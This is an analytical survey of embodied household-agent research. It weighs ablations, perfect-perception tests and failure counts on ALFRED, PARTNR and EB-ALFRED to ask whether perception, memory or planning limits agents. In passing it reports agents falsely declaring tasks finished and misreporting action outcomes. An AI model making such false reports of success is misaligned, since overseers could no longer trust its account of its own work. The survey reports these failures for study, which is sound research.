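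Even with true distances and outlines in place of its networks' estimates, the agent failed 41% of its tasks and was hardly more efficient. The ratio of its weighted success rate to its plain success rate rose from 0.25 to 0.29, compared with 0.94 for people in ALFRED's human trial. The true labels cover only what the camera can see, so the agent still had to work out where to look.

Removing the GPT-4 planner cut success by 5.3 points, to 30.57%. The second GPT-4 component took over the planning, so the drop measures the difference between two ways of planning with the same language model, not the effect of having no planning.

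The success rate rose when the team removed any of three other parts. It rose by 1.9 points without a component that summarises the scene for the executor, by 1.5 without a rule for returning to where the agent had sliced something, and by 0.3 without a second map that pools several views of each object. These rises are probably noise, because with 821 instructions each success rate has a sampling error of about 3 points either way. The paper also reports a score of 38.12% in the same rooms for what appears to be the same complete agent, 2.2 points above the figure used in these comparisons.

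*OPEx* concludes that perception and low-level action are the critical bottlenecks. The evidence for perception is good, at least for this agent, but the evidence for action is much weaker. The paper never tested perfect movement or handling, and the most useful of the agent's movement rules made a difference of 1.4 points.

The team also tested decision-making on its own, in ALFWorld's text mode. OPEx completed 73% of the 134 unseen tasks. Some failures occurred because the agent had not been given the simulator's rules. For example, it kept trying to pick up objects when it was already holding one, which the simulator does not allow. The team then split reasoning and acting between two model components and gave them a list of such rules. Success rose to 78% with rules that a language model derived from the agent's own exploration, and to 84% with rules that people supplied.

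### What the ESCAPE experiments isolate

Qian and colleagues changed their 2026 agent, ESCAPE, in seven ways and averaged each result over three runs. The table shows success rates in the validation rooms.

| Version of ESCAPE | Unseen rooms | Seen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 61.27% | 62.32% |
| True outlines when handling objects | 63.82% (+2.55) | 62.56% (+0.24) |
| Fixed description of each object type for outlining | 58.83% (−2.44) | 60.98% (−1.34) |
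| No interruption of planned routes | 57.13% (−4.14) | 57.59% (−4.73) |
| Current image left out of the memory | 52.74% (−8.53) | 53.54% (−8.78) |
| Finer map (120 × 120 cells) | 52.86% (−8.41) | 53.54% (−8.78) |
| Coarser map (80 × 80 cells) | 52.25% (−9.02) | 52.68% (−9.64) |
| No memory of earlier steps | 27.16% (−34.11) | 42.80% (−19.52) |

With true outlines, the agent completed only about 21 more of the 821 unseen validation tasks. Qian and colleagues conclude that the agent's own outlines aren't the bottleneck. That seems right, since those outlines already had an average intersection over union of 0.78 with the true ones in unseen rooms. The agent's map was less accurate, at 0.65, but the agent kept using it in this experiment, so it is unknown how much a perfect map would help.

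Removing memory caused by far the largest fall in success. The fall was much greater in unseen rooms, perhaps because the network can partly predict the layout of rooms it was trained in. Successful episodes also became less efficient, as the ratio of weighted to plain success fell from 0.62 to 0.35.

As with handling in the worked example, the large fall could mean that ESCAPE's memory works well, so none of this shows that poor memory causes the complete agent to fail 39% of tasks. To find out how many failures poor memory causes, Qian and colleagues would have to give the agent a perfect record of everything it had seen.

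Making the map finer lowered performance about as much as making it coarser, so the loss can't simply reflect a lack of detail. Only the standard map, with 100 × 100 cells, matches the length of the agent's steps. A loss in an ablation can therefore come from a poor fit between parts, and here the mismatch between map and steps lowered performance more than three times as much as perfect outlines raised it.

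Leaving the current image out of the memory is harder to interpret. Qian and colleagues describe this version as working from the previous step's memory. Presumably the memory was only one step out of date, since the agent completed half its tasks and could hardly have done so without ever adding anything to its map.

### Outlining an object, finding it and choosing it

Before an agent picks up a mug to wash it, it works out that the instruction refers to a mug, finds one in the room, and outlines it in the image. All three steps are part of object grounding, but replacing the agent's outlines with perfect ones, as Qian and colleagues did, tests only the third.

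ESCAPE improves only slightly when the simulator gives it true object outlines, but object grounding may still cause many of its failures. True outlines don't help when the parser has mistaken a mug for a bowl, because the simulator will then correctly outline a bowl, or when the mug is in a closed cabinet, because there is nothing to outline.

The perfect-vision test in OPEx went further than the one in ESCAPE by also putting true distances and labels into the map, so any object the agent saw appeared in the right place under the right name. This may be one reason why OPEx gained 23.5 points and ESCAPE only 2.6, although OPEx also had more failures to correct. Neither experiment told the agent about objects it had not yet seen or corrected its understanding of the instruction.

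Choosing an object is also easier in ALFRED than it would be in a home, because any mug will do. Someone who asks for "my mug" wants a particular one, and none of these ALFRED experiments tests whether an agent can pick it out.

### Three small improvements in RePlan-Bot

Gong and colleagues built RePlan-Bot by adding three parts to the modular agent CAPEAM. They then removed each part in turn and measured success in ALFRED's unseen test rooms, where the complete agent scored 47.61%.

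- **Revising the plan.** A language model checks the subgoals at the start and again if one takes too long. In one task, it added the step of opening a microwave before putting a tomato inside. Without this part, success fell by 2.87 points.
- **Guided search.** A language model suggests a likely type of furniture, and the agent checks each piece of that type in turn. Without this part, success fell by 1.70 points.
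- **Correcting actions.** A vision network looks at the current image before each basic action. If a knife is out of reach, for instance, it replaces "pick up" with a step forward. Without this part, success fell by 2.41 points.

The experiment measures how much better the new methods are than the old ones, because the agent used an older method whenever a new one was removed. Without the language model, it still searched, using the coarse grid of likely places that earlier modular agents use, so the fall of 1.70 points doesn't measure how much searching matters. Removing the first part left CAPEAM's original planner in place.

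The three drops add up to 6.98 points, but RePlan-Bot scored only 4.44 points higher than CAPEAM in Gong and colleagues' own run of CAPEAM. Some excess is normal when parts support one another. If each part multiplied the success rate by a fixed factor, the individual results would imply a total gain of about 6.7 points. That is still well above 4.44, so either the parts depend on one another more heavily than this assumes or some of the measured effects are noise.

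There is a serious chance that the drops in success rate are noise. They amount to about 44, 26 and 37 of the 1,529 test instructions, and each success rate has a sampling error of about 2.5 points either way. All three parts probably help a little, since goal-condition scores also fell, but we can't tell from these results which helps most.

### PARTNR and its human trial

PARTNR separates planning, perception and physical skills more clearly than any of the ALFRED experiments, and it has human scores for the same tasks. Chang and colleagues divide the tasks that the robot and its simulated human partner share into four types, which can overlap:

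- **Unconstrained:** move all the dirty plates to the sink.
- **Spatial:** place the books next to each other on the shelf.
- **Temporal:** take the candles off the dining table before bringing the plates.
- **Heterogeneous:** wash the dishes before putting them away. The robot can't wash anything, so its partner has to do that part.

Tasks have an average of 4.7 conditions, compared with 2.55 in ALFRED. The software checks the whole episode, not just the final state, because some conditions concern the order of events.

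For the human trial, an annotation company recruited 129 people without special expertise. They watched a training video and completed four practice tasks, plus another in the same house, before the trial began. They attempted 1,000 validation tasks and 1,000 test tasks with a keyboard and mouse, both alone and in pairs.

People succeeded on 93% of the validation tasks in both settings. On the test tasks, they succeeded on 89% alone and 85% in pairs.

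For these success rates, Chang and colleagues gave people up to three tries at each task and counted the successful try, or the best one if all failed. After each failure, people received a written explanation of what had gone wrong. Their first-attempt success rate could therefore be much lower than 93%. If every try had an independent 59% chance of success, people would complete 93% of tasks within three tries. The real first-attempt rate is probably higher than 59%, because some tasks are harder than others and extra tries help less with those.

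The researchers also removed tasks that nobody had solved in six tries, three alone and three in pairs. This is a sensible way to remove impossible tasks, but it also removes some of the hardest solvable ones, which raises the human score further.

### Where PARTNR's 30% comes from

Most of the planners in Chang and colleagues' experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model. The model received a written description of the house, chose skills such as exploring a room or picking up an object, and had one attempt at each task. The table gives the main results on the validation tasks.

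| Who acted | Perception | Physical skills | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Images on a screen | Keyboard and mouse | 93% | 3,047 |
| Hand-written expert program | Perfect, with all objects known in advance | Perfect | 84% | 1,261 |
| One model controlling both partners | Perfect, with all objects known in advance | Perfect | 74% | 1,347 |
| One model controlling both partners | Perfect, for objects seen so far | Perfect | 74% | 2,298 |
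| Separate model for each partner | Perfect, for objects seen so far | Perfect | 73% | 3,295 |
| Separate model for each partner | Perfect, for objects seen so far | Learned | 57% | 6,495 |
| Separate model for each partner | Learned map | Learned | 30% | 12,491 |

The often-quoted comparison of 93% for people with 30% for the agent uses the agent's result from the last row, where both perception and physical skills are learned. Chang and colleagues describe this result as a gap in planning, but the same planner completed 73% of the tasks when perception and skills were perfect, which reduces the gap from 63 points to 20.

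The two-step drop from 73% to 30% suggests that learned skills reduced success by 16 points and learned perception by 27. As in the worked example, this split depends on the order in which the parts are replaced. Chang and colleagues never tested perfect skills with learned perception. If learned perception reduced success by the same proportion with perfect skills, the success rate would be 0.73 × 0.30/0.57, or about 38%. Perception would then account for 35 points of the drop and skills for only 8. Perception has the larger effect in either order, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

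The learned map in the last row came from ConceptGraphs, which detects objects in images and groups them by room. Its errors included labelling shelves as tables and assigning a living-room table to a bedroom. But the simulated human partner still used a perfect map, and an appendix suggests that the simulator continued to mark which objects were visible as the agents moved around. An agent that relied entirely on its own vision might do worse. The appendix also gives 25% for what seems to be the same condition, without explaining the difference.

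The learned skills were limited too, because neural networks drove the robot's base and arm but the simulator attached an object to the gripper once the two were close enough. The 16-point fall therefore doesn't reflect the difficulty of learning to grasp, which BEHAVIOR's robots have to do.

PARTNR also directly tests how much finding objects matters when recognition is perfect. Giving the planner every object's location kept its success rate on the validation tasks at 74% but cut the number of steps by 41%. The planner already had the layout of the house and a ready-made skill for searching a room, so lacking the locations mainly slowed it down. On the harder test tasks, the same information raised success from 56% to 67%.

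Planning remained a weakness even with perfect perception and perfect skills. Under these conditions, separate planners succeeded on 82% of unconstrained tasks but 60% of temporal ones and 66% of heterogeneous ones. The models skipped steps, did them in the wrong order or undid work they had already finished. They also chose the wrong object to move or the wrong furniture to put it on, which perfect perception doesn't prevent.

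Chang and colleagues also replaced the simulated partner with a real person. Teams of a person and a robot controlled by Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on 91% of the validation tasks, because people could work around the robot's mistakes. But the teams needed 4,268 steps on average, 40% more than a person working alone. Two people working together needed 2,370.

### Later planners in the same houses

Newer language models narrow the part of the gap that comes from planning. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. It succeeded on 77% to 81% of PARTNR tasks, depending on how much of the house it could see and whether one model controlled both partners. GPT-4o succeeded on 69% to 77%. Both models received written descriptions and used ready-made skills, so their results should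 be compared with the 73% and 74% in the table, not the 30%.

It is not entirely clear what Li and colleagues measured. They define "success rate" as the share of individual decisions that worked and "percent complete" as the share of tasks completed. If so, o3-mini completed 86% to 92% of its tasks, about the same share as people. But their main figures for Llama 3.1 70B match Chang and colleagues' published results, in which "success rate" is the share of tasks fully completed and "percent complete" gives partial credit. So o3-mini's success rate of 77% to 81% is probably the right figure to compare with the human score. Each model also ran for ten hours, so slower models attempted fewer tasks, and differences of a few points may not mean much.

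All the models that Li and colleagues tested made mistakes about their own position. In one task, a model found a sushi mat on the kitchen counter and tried to pick it up from too far away. It walked to the counter after receiving an error message about the distance. Without such messages, the models would probably have failed more tasks because of similar mistakes.

Later research on PARTNR still uses perfect information. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) studies how partners keep track of each other on the same 1,000 validation tasks, with perfect perception and skills. *LLawCo* (2026) adds a way for partners to communicate. Such work can improve coordination, but higher scores under these conditions don't show that an agent can carry out the same tasks from camera images.

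*BT-Agent* (2026) tests that step more directly by running the same 39 tasks in text and in Habitat, the simulator that PARTNR uses. The agents used a language model with nine billion parameters. Only 57.3% of the runs that succeeded in text also succeeded in Habitat, where the agent had to sense its surroundings and move through them. That implies that about 293 runs succeeded in text and about 125 of those failed in Habitat.

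Of the 188 successful runs in Habitat, 20 had failed in text. In one of the text runs, the agent kept asking about an object that wasn't there until it ran out of time, but in Habitat it reported that it couldn't find the object and finished. Some of the difference between paired runs therefore comes from variation in the model's decisions, so sensing and movement can't explain all 125 new failures.

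### Combinations still to be tested

In the experiments on ALFRED and PARTNR, no single repair brought an agent up to the human score. OPEx completed 59% of its tasks with perfect vision, and ESCAPE completed 64% with perfect outlines, compared with a human score of 91% on ALFRED's test set. On PARTNR, Llama 3.1 70B was still 20 points behind people when given both perfect perception and perfect skills. The experiments also suggest that an accurate record of the home matters more than precise outlines. Perfect outlines barely helped ESCAPE, but it did much worse without its memory, as did agents on PARTNR when they worked from a faulty map.

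The existing tests don't show how the remaining failures of current agents divide between understanding, finding and planning. The most obvious missing test for ESCAPE would give it correct subgoals, because language errors are the largest category in Qian and colleagues' own count of failures. A second would give it the true position of every object, and a third would do both. Bang and colleagues gave their agent correct subgoals and expert movement at the same time, so their result can't separate the effects of planning and navigation.

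None of these substitutions used GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, the general-purpose models that led the Embodied Agent Arena. Replacing their view of a room with a complete and correct description would show how much of their failure rate comes from vision. Another test would be to give them a correct plan while they still work from images.

Chen and colleagues come closest to testing combinations systematically, but they don't replace any part of an agent with perfect information. In one set of results, having GPT-5 mini review its failed attempts raised its success rate from 20% to 40%. Every rate in that set is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten tasks per combination, so the improvement may amount to two tasks.

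A full test of four parts (understanding, mapping, searching and handling) would need 16 runs, one for each combination of perfect and ordinary parts. On ALFRED's 821 unseen validation instructions, this would take about 13,000 episodes. An effect as large as OPEx's gain from perfect vision would be easy to detect, but effects as small as those in RePlan-Bot would still be hard to tell from noise.

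## What failed episodes show about planning and task length

Researchers can look for an agent's weaknesses without rebuilding it by labelling each failed episode with a cause, such as planning, navigation, perception or interaction. Zhai, Sha and Li (2026) counted failures this way on ALFRED and concluded in *AtomTree* that planning has replaced seeing, moving and handling objects as the main bottleneck on long tasks. That fits the agent whose failures they counted, but other agents fail mostly for other reasons, and some apparent planning errors are failures to keep track of what the agent has already done.

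### How researchers label a failure

Each team defines its own error categories. *ERA* (2025), which trains vision-language models to act in simulated homes, defines a perception error as a wrong description of the current state, a reasoning error as a mistake about that state or about what has already happened, and a planning error as a mistake about future steps. If an agent washes a lettuce twice because it has no record of the first wash, that is probably a reasoning error under *ERA*'s definitions. Zhai and colleagues have no category for reasoning errors, so they would probably call it a planning error.

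A single episode can also fit several labels. Chen and colleagues describe an ALFRED agent that had to chill some bread and take it to the countertop. The agent put the bread in the fridge, lost track of it and declared the task finished. This failure could count as an incomplete plan, a memory error or a false report of success. With a memory that recorded each change of state, the agent took the bread out again and headed for the countertop. This suggests memory was the problem, though it is only one episode.

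When several things go wrong in an episode, classifying the failure means choosing which error to count as the cause. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed runs by language-model agents, attributes each failure to the first subtask that went wrong, ignoring mistakes that the agent corrected itself. This makes sense when one mistake causes all the later ones, but the first visible error may have an earlier cause. For example, if an agent puts a table in the wrong place on its map and then walks into it, the collision will probably be recorded as a navigation failure. A better route planner wouldn't have prevented it, because the route was correct according to the map.

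*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) sets a stricter standard by looking for the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. But its annotators had to judge this from finished records, and their guidelines tell them to "allow for some subjectivity" and to vote on uncertain cases.

Experts disagree fairly often when they label agents' failures. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had two experts label the same 40 failures of agents that browsed websites, ran databases or moved objects, among other tasks. The experts' kappa score was 0.61, meaning that they reached 61% of the possible agreement beyond chance. When a language model did the same job, its labels matched one expert's more closely (0.84) than the other expert's did. The model could therefore reproduce one person's judgments, but those judgments may still have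 been wrong.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell whether an error caused a failure or was a coincidence by reading the record of a finished episode. They propose restoring the simulator to an earlier point in the episode, changing one thing, and letting the agent continue. If the agent finishes the task when the error is corrected but not otherwise, the error was a cause of the failure.

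Household simulators should suit this method, but it needs a control in which nothing changes. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a different test environment, up to 20 continued differently from the original run, although the saved copies were identical. The copies left out the simulator's position in its sequence of random numbers. None of the household failure counts below includes a test of this kind, so their labels are informed guesses about causes.

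### FLARE's planning errors

Zhai and colleagues examined FLARE, an agent that prompts a language model for a complete plan at the start of each task. The prompt includes a few solved examples and information about what the agent can see. FLARE completes 32.57% of ALFRED's tasks in unseen test rooms.

Zhai and colleagues grouped the agent's failures in validation rooms it had seen in training by the length of the reference plan. For plans of at most seven steps, planning errors made up 38.9% of failures, interaction errors 35.2%, and navigation and perception errors the remaining 26% or so. For longer plans, planning errors made up 68.7%. As the team raised the cut-off from five steps to 15, the share of planning errors among failures on the longer plans rose from around 50% to nearly 100%.

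The reported correlation between the cut-off and the share of planning errors is 0.89. The reported probability that chance would produce it, about 1 in 50,000, is too small because the groups overlap. A failure on a task with a very long plan counts at every cut-off, so the points on the graph aren't independent. The share of planning errors does seem to rise with the cut-off, but the labelling rule may have produced some of that rise.

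Because FLARE writes its whole plan in advance, an observer can spot a mistake in the last step even if the agent got stuck on the second. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of being planned wrongly and a 10% chance of being carried out wrongly, however long the task is. If every episode with a faulty plan counts as a planning failure, planning accounts for 42% of failures on five-step tasks and 54% on 12-step tasks. If each failure is attributed to the first error the agent encounters, planning accounts for 34% at both lengths.

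Zhai and colleagues found a steeper rise than the one in this example, so FLARE probably makes more planning errors per step on long tasks. But the shares overstate the effect if the team checked the plan first.

### Planning and keeping track

AtomTree, the agent that Zhai and colleagues built in response, plans as it acts instead of following a complete plan. At each step, a language model (DeepSeek-V3) either splits the current subgoal into smaller ones or chooses an action. If the subgoal is to slice a tomato and the agent is in front of it with a knife, the model chooses "slice". Otherwise it adds subgoals for finding the knife, picking it up and going to the tomato.

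The model receives the current subgoal, the name of the object in the agent's hand and the names of the objects in view. It also receives a memory that lists the objects seen so far and the actions tried, with their outcomes. When an action fails or stalls, AtomTree goes back to the subgoal above it and plans that part again.

AtomTree completed 41.20% of tasks in unseen test rooms, working from the goal sentence alone and without training on ALFRED's demonstrations. To see where the improvement came from, the team started with a version that chose one action at a time and added the parts in turn:

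| Version | Unseen validation rooms | Seen validation rooms |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 14.01% | 15.24% |
| With subgoals | 24.73% (+10.7) | 27.20% (+12.0) |
| With subgoals and memory | 40.19% (+15.5) | 38.78% (+11.6) |
| With subgoals, memory and replanning | 42.39% (+2.2) | 40.98% (+2.2) |

Memory brought the largest gain in unseen rooms, and in seen rooms it helped about as much as subgoals did. The gain from replanning was small enough to be noise.

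In one of the paper's examples, the agent has washed a lettuce and its next subgoal is "put the washed lettuce into the refrigerator". Without memory, the language model is told only that the agent is holding a lettuce, so it sends the agent back to the sink, possibly over and over. A person given the same information couldn't do any better. The model plans correctly once it is told what has already happened, so the error comes from the missing memory rather than from the planning.

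Some of the 15.5 points come from the list of objects rather than from remembering actions, because the list helps the model work out what an instruction refers to. If someone asks for a potato on "the white table" and the only table seen so far is a dining table, the model can choose that one.

Forgetting also explains less about FLARE, whose failures prompted the study. FLARE's next step is written down, so it doesn't need to track whether it has washed the lettuce. Another failure in the paper seems closer to a true planning error. After putting down the first of two spray bottles, a planner that relied on solved examples turned to a cabinet it didn't need to open. Zhai and colleagues suspect it was following an irrelevant example.

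*BrainMem* (2026) offers further evidence that memory reduces planning errors. With GPT-4o as the planner, an agent failed 131 EB-ALFRED tasks without memory, mostly because of reasoning and planning errors, and 75 with BrainMem's memory system. If both versions attempted all 300 tasks, the success rate rose from 56% to 75%. The system has several layers of memory, so the improvement may not come only from tracking the current task.

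With the memory system, perception errors rose from 5% to 16% of failures, or from about seven episodes to 12. This is probably because fewer planning errors let more episodes reach a point where a perception error could make them fail. The memory system presumably didn't make GPT-4o worse at recognising objects.

### Other agents fail for other reasons

Qian and colleagues report how every ESCAPE episode ended on the validation set. Their percentages are shares of all episodes, including successes:

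| Outcome | Unseen rooms | Seen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 61.27% | 62.32% |
| Language error | 19.24% | 18.29% |
| Navigation collision | 11.57% | 6.46% |
| Interaction failure | 5.61% | 9.02% |
| Object not found | 2.31% | 3.91% |

Language errors account for half of the failures in unseen rooms, 158 out of 318. ESCAPE's parser makes plans by filling in fixed templates, so a misread instruction leads to a wrong plan. ESCAPE's "language errors" therefore overlap heavily with FLARE's "planning errors". The last row of the table may also include some planning problems. Qian and colleagues suspect that many of the missing objects were in closed containers, and the templates have no step for opening one to look inside.

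ESCAPE succeeded in 61.27% of all episodes and in 76% of those without a language error. If the tasks it parsed incorrectly are no harder than the rest, a perfect parser would raise its overall success rate to about 76%. This would close roughly half of the gap to the human score of 91%, although people were tested in different rooms. Collisions and failed interactions would cause most of the remaining failures.

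The label "interaction failure" is a poor guide to what needs repairing. In seen rooms, these failures ended 9% of ESCAPE's episodes, yet giving the agent perfect object outlines raised success by only 0.24 points. Most of the failures must have had a cause other than poor outlines, such as the agent standing in the wrong place, or else the agent failed in some other way once the outlines were corrected.

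Xu and colleagues were better placed to find causes. RoboAgent, their agent, splits the work among several modules that each give a written answer, so the team could check by hand which answer was wrong. On EB-ALFRED it failed about 99 tasks:

- About half of the failures came from visual grounding. The agent overlooked an object that was small or partly hidden, or misunderstood a description of it.
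- In 18%, it misread the instruction.
- In 17%, low-level control failed, sometimes perhaps because of the simulator. For example, the agent stood near an object but couldn't interact with it.
- In 9%, the instruction was ambiguous, such as asking for "a bottle" when the task required a spray bottle and the agent chose a soap bottle.
- In 3%, it ignored a condition for an action, for instance by trying to put something in a closed cabinet.
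- In 1%, it misreported the outcome of earlier actions.

GPT-4o, tested on the same benchmark in *BrainMem*, showed almost the reverse pattern, with few perception errors and many planning errors. The two papers defined error types differently, so a misunderstood description could count as a perception error in one and a reasoning error in the other. But RoboAgent had also trained on thousands of ALFRED tasks, which gave it practice with the kinds of plan that EB-ALFRED requires. Few planning errors remained, so errors in recognising objects made up a larger share of its total.

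The choice of tasks also affects each error type's share of the failures. In ALFWorld, where instructions follow fixed templates, Xu and colleagues report no errors in reading them. RoboAgent failed about 30 tasks there: 13 through object recognition, six because it ran out of steps while searching, six through control, and five because it ignored a condition such as closing the microwave before heating something. In an extreme example from a data set on agent safety, Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that one channel carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the designers had used that channel in 84.6% of the tasks.

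### Is planning the main bottleneck?

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen3.5 family on ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks, using images. When a model chose each action directly, an average of 39.8% of episodes across three model sizes failed because an action didn't work as intended, for instance because it involved the wrong object. Another 48.8% ended without reaching the goal.

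The team then used the same models in an agent that explores first and plans afterwards. The model explores until it has recorded the objects and locations the task requires. A planner that knows the simulator's rules then removes every action that is impossible at that point, and a search compares sequences of the remaining actions. This agent failed only 5.5% of the tasks on average. In 4.5% of tasks it had missed or misplaced an object while exploring, and in 1.0% it had the facts it needed but didn't reach the goal.

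With the largest model, the team also changed the planning method while keeping the recorded facts the same:

| Planning method | Success in ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Model writes the plan unaided | 15.4% |
| Impossible actions removed | 32.3% |
| Search only | 29.2% |
| Both | 95.5% |

Since only the planning changed, planning was the bottleneck for this model. The result is stronger evidence than a count of labels, and it shows how completely the right software can remove such a bottleneck. But the planner received a formal version of the simulator's rules, and it took its goal from the benchmark's coded description of the task, so it didn't have to interpret an English sentence. About half of ESCAPE's failures come from that interpretation step.

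Results on ALFRED itself suggest the opposite. Given only the goal sentence, ESCAPE completed 56.04% of tasks in unseen test rooms, 15 points more than AtomTree. ESCAPE uses a parser and templates from 2021, while AtomTree uses a large language model that can revise its plan at any time. AtomTree moves around and handles objects with the same kind of software as earlier modular agents, so ESCAPE's advantage probably comes from its better mapping and control. Zhai and colleagues state that the best systems remain below 50% on ALFRED, but their comparison leaves out ESCAPE and DISCO.

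Planning is thus the main bottleneck for FLARE and for general-purpose models that have to work out a simulator's rules as they go. It is not the main bottleneck for RoboAgent, which was trained on the tasks, or for an agent with a formal planner. For ESCAPE, reading the instruction and acting on it are about equally limiting.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks would be harder even for an agent that planned perfectly, because they give it more chances to fail. The simplest model assumes that every subgoal has the same probability of success, p, that the subgoals are independent, and that the agent can't recover from a failed one. For a task with n subgoals:

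success rate = pⁿ, so p = (success rate)^(1/n)

ALFRED tasks have 7.5 subgoals on average, according to Shridhar and colleagues. If we round that up to eight, ESCAPE's 60.79% success rate on whole tasks implies a success rate of about 94.0% per subgoal, or one failure in 17. People's 91% implies about 98.8%, or one failure in 85. The 30-point gap on whole tasks corresponds to a gap of less than five points per subgoal.

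*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to show how the length of task an agent can complete grows with its accuracy on each step. If an agent completes each subgoal with probability p, its success rate falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) subgoals. ESCAPE's success rate would fall to 50% after about 11 subgoals, and people's after about 59. Halving ESCAPE's error rate to 3% per subgoal would raise its success rate on eight-subgoal tasks to 78%.

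This calculation assumes nothing about planning, so an agent that always had the right plan but sometimes stood too far from an object would show the same decline. A lower score on long tasks is therefore evidence of poor planning only if it falls faster than compounding predicts, or if someone has shown that the extra errors are planning errors.

### Where the simple model fails

ESCAPE's language errors break the assumption of independence. The agent reads the instruction once, at the start, and a misreading can spoil a task with two subgoals as easily as one with 16. Suppose that 19.24% of test episodes fail this way whatever their length, as in the unseen validation rooms, and that the other failures compound as before. To reach 60.79% on eight-subgoal tasks, the agent must then complete 96.5% of subgoals when it has understood the task. The two versions agree at eight subgoals and differ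 elsewhere:

| Subgoals | ESCAPE, all errors compound | ESCAPE, language errors occur once | People, all errors compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 98% |
| 4 | 78% | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | 61% | 61% | 91% |
| 12 | 47% | 53% | 87% |
| 16 | 37% | 46% | 83% |

The gap between ESCAPE and people grows from 9 points on the shortest tasks to 46 on the longest if all errors compound, but from 22 to 37 if language errors occur only once. Success rates by task length would show which estimate is more accurate. The human figures have the same weakness, since a misleading instruction can also make a person fail the whole episode.

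In Albinhassan and colleagues' tests, the largest model's unaided plans succeeded in 61.0% of tasks in VirtualHome and 15.4% in ALFWorld. Successful plans were slightly longer in ALFWorld, averaging 8.0 actions compared with 6.4 in VirtualHome. As a rough estimate, success in ALFWorld would have been about 54% if the extra length were the only difference. Most of the drop must come from other differences, such as the number of similar objects and containers that the agent has to tell apart. Longer tasks also aren't always harder. RoboAgent did better on EmbodiedBench's long tasks than on its basic ones.

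Wang and colleagues tested length more directly by giving two 2025 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, tasks of the same kind with more steps. Success held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply, whereas simple compounding would have reduced it by the same proportion with each extra subgoal. In tasks that involved moving objects, success fell steeply after even a small extension. A sudden drop suggests that something other than the number of chances to fail has changed. For example, the agent may have lost track of an earlier condition.

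*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". One of its examples is Vending-Bench, in which language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop, from which it rarely recovers. A household agent that keeps washing the same lettuce fails similarly. Once it has lost track, its chance of completing the next subgoal is close to zero rather than 94%.

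Dependence between steps can also help the agent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that accuracy changes during a task and that models may correct their own mistakes. ALFRED allows such corrections because an episode continues until more than ten actions have failed. An agent that fails to pick up a mug can step closer and try again, so a failed action doesn't necessarily mean a failed subgoal.

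A limited budget also makes subgoals depend on one another, because a long search for the first object leaves less time for the second. This may be one reason the two best models in the Embodied Agent Arena placed one object in 15 of 16 attempts but two objects in only 9 of 16. Compounding alone would lead to about 14 successes with two objects.

Researchers could measure these effects with a test devised for the first ALFRED agent. Shridhar and colleagues replayed the expert demonstration up to a given subgoal, then let the agent attempt that subgoal from a correct starting point. Multiplying the success rates for all the subgoals in a task gives the success rate to expect for the whole task if earlier mistakes did no lasting damage. If the agent's actual success rate is lower, the difference shows how much its own earlier actions reduced it.

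ChainSWE, a benchmark described by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, provides a similar comparison for coding agents. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when given a correct copy of the earlier work for each bug, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

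## What tests of single skills show

A failed episode usually involves several difficulties, so the cause given for the failure depends partly on who labels it. Researchers can make a cleaner comparison by changing one demand of a task and keeping the rest similar, or by testing a single skill on its own. In the 2026 results, long tasks are no longer reliably harder than short ones for capable agents, at least when objects are easy to find. There is also evidence that a model can do badly on a test of one skill without failing many tasks because of it.

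### Six kinds of household task

EB-ALFRED's 300 tasks fall into six subsets of 50, which Yang and colleagues designed to test different abilities:

- **Base:** ordinary tasks of low to medium difficulty.
- **Common sense:** the instruction describes an object indirectly. For example, a fridge becomes "a receptacle that can keep food fresh for several days".
- **Complex instruction:** longer text, some of it irrelevant, surrounds the request.
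- **Spatial awareness:** the instruction identifies an object by its position relative to other objects.
- **Visual appearance:** the instruction identifies an object by features such as colour or shape.
- **Long horizon:** the task typically takes more than 15 steps.

Yang and colleagues tested 19 models in early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall success rate, 64.0%, compared with 56.3% for GPT-4o and 40.0% for the best open-weight model.

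Agents in several 2026 papers do better, mostly through added memory or training. *BrainMem* added memory to the older models, and Xu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model for RoboAgent. *EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave a Qwen model advice drawn from its attempts at other tasks. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) trained one small model to act and another to check its proposed actions. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to explain and correct failures. The table gives the highest score these five teams reported on each subset.

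| Subset | Highest of the 19 models, 2025 | Highest in 2026 | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 72% | 88% | BrainMem with Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Common sense | 66% | 80% | BrainMem with Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Complex instruction | 76% | 84% | BrainMem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Spatial awareness | 58% | 72% | BrainMem with GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Visual appearance | 60% | 78% | RoboAgent |
| Long horizon | 58% | 84% | BrainMem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

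The long-horizon score rose most, by 26 points. But no single agent achieved all six of the 2026 scores, and picking the best of many results on 50 tasks favours results that are high partly by luck. A score of 84% on 50 tasks has a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 71% to 92%.

BrainMem's scores may also reflect some learning during the test, because the system updates its memory after every episode and records whether it succeeded. Gu and colleagues ruled out such learning in their own agent by building each set of advice from two thirds of the tasks, freezing it, and testing on the remaining third. Their agent completed 68.3% of EB-ALFRED overall, compared with about 75% for BrainMem.

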